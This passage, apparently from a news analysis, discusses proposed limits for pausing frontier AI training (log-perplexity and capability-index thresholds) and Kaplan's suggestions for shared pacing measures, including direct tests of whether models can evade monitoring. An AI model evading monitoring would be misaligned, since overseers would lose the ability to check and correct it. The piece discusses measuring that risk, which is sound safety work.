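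Adding a second limit would close part of the gap. For example, developers could agree to stop if log-perplexity fell below 0.88 or the capability index rose above 145. GPT-4.5 would have crossed the first limit and o3 the second, while GPT-4o and o1 would have crossed neither. The index still depends on good elicitation. It also averages over many tasks, so a model could score below 145 and still be unusually good at hacking.

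According to IT之家, Kaplan proposes combining benchmarks that test models after post-training, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors based inside companies. Kaplan also suggests that developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree that loss should not be the only measure. Kaplan wrote of being "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing", but the two companies have not yet agreed on a number, a common test text, or the monitoring result that would allow training to continue past the first limit.
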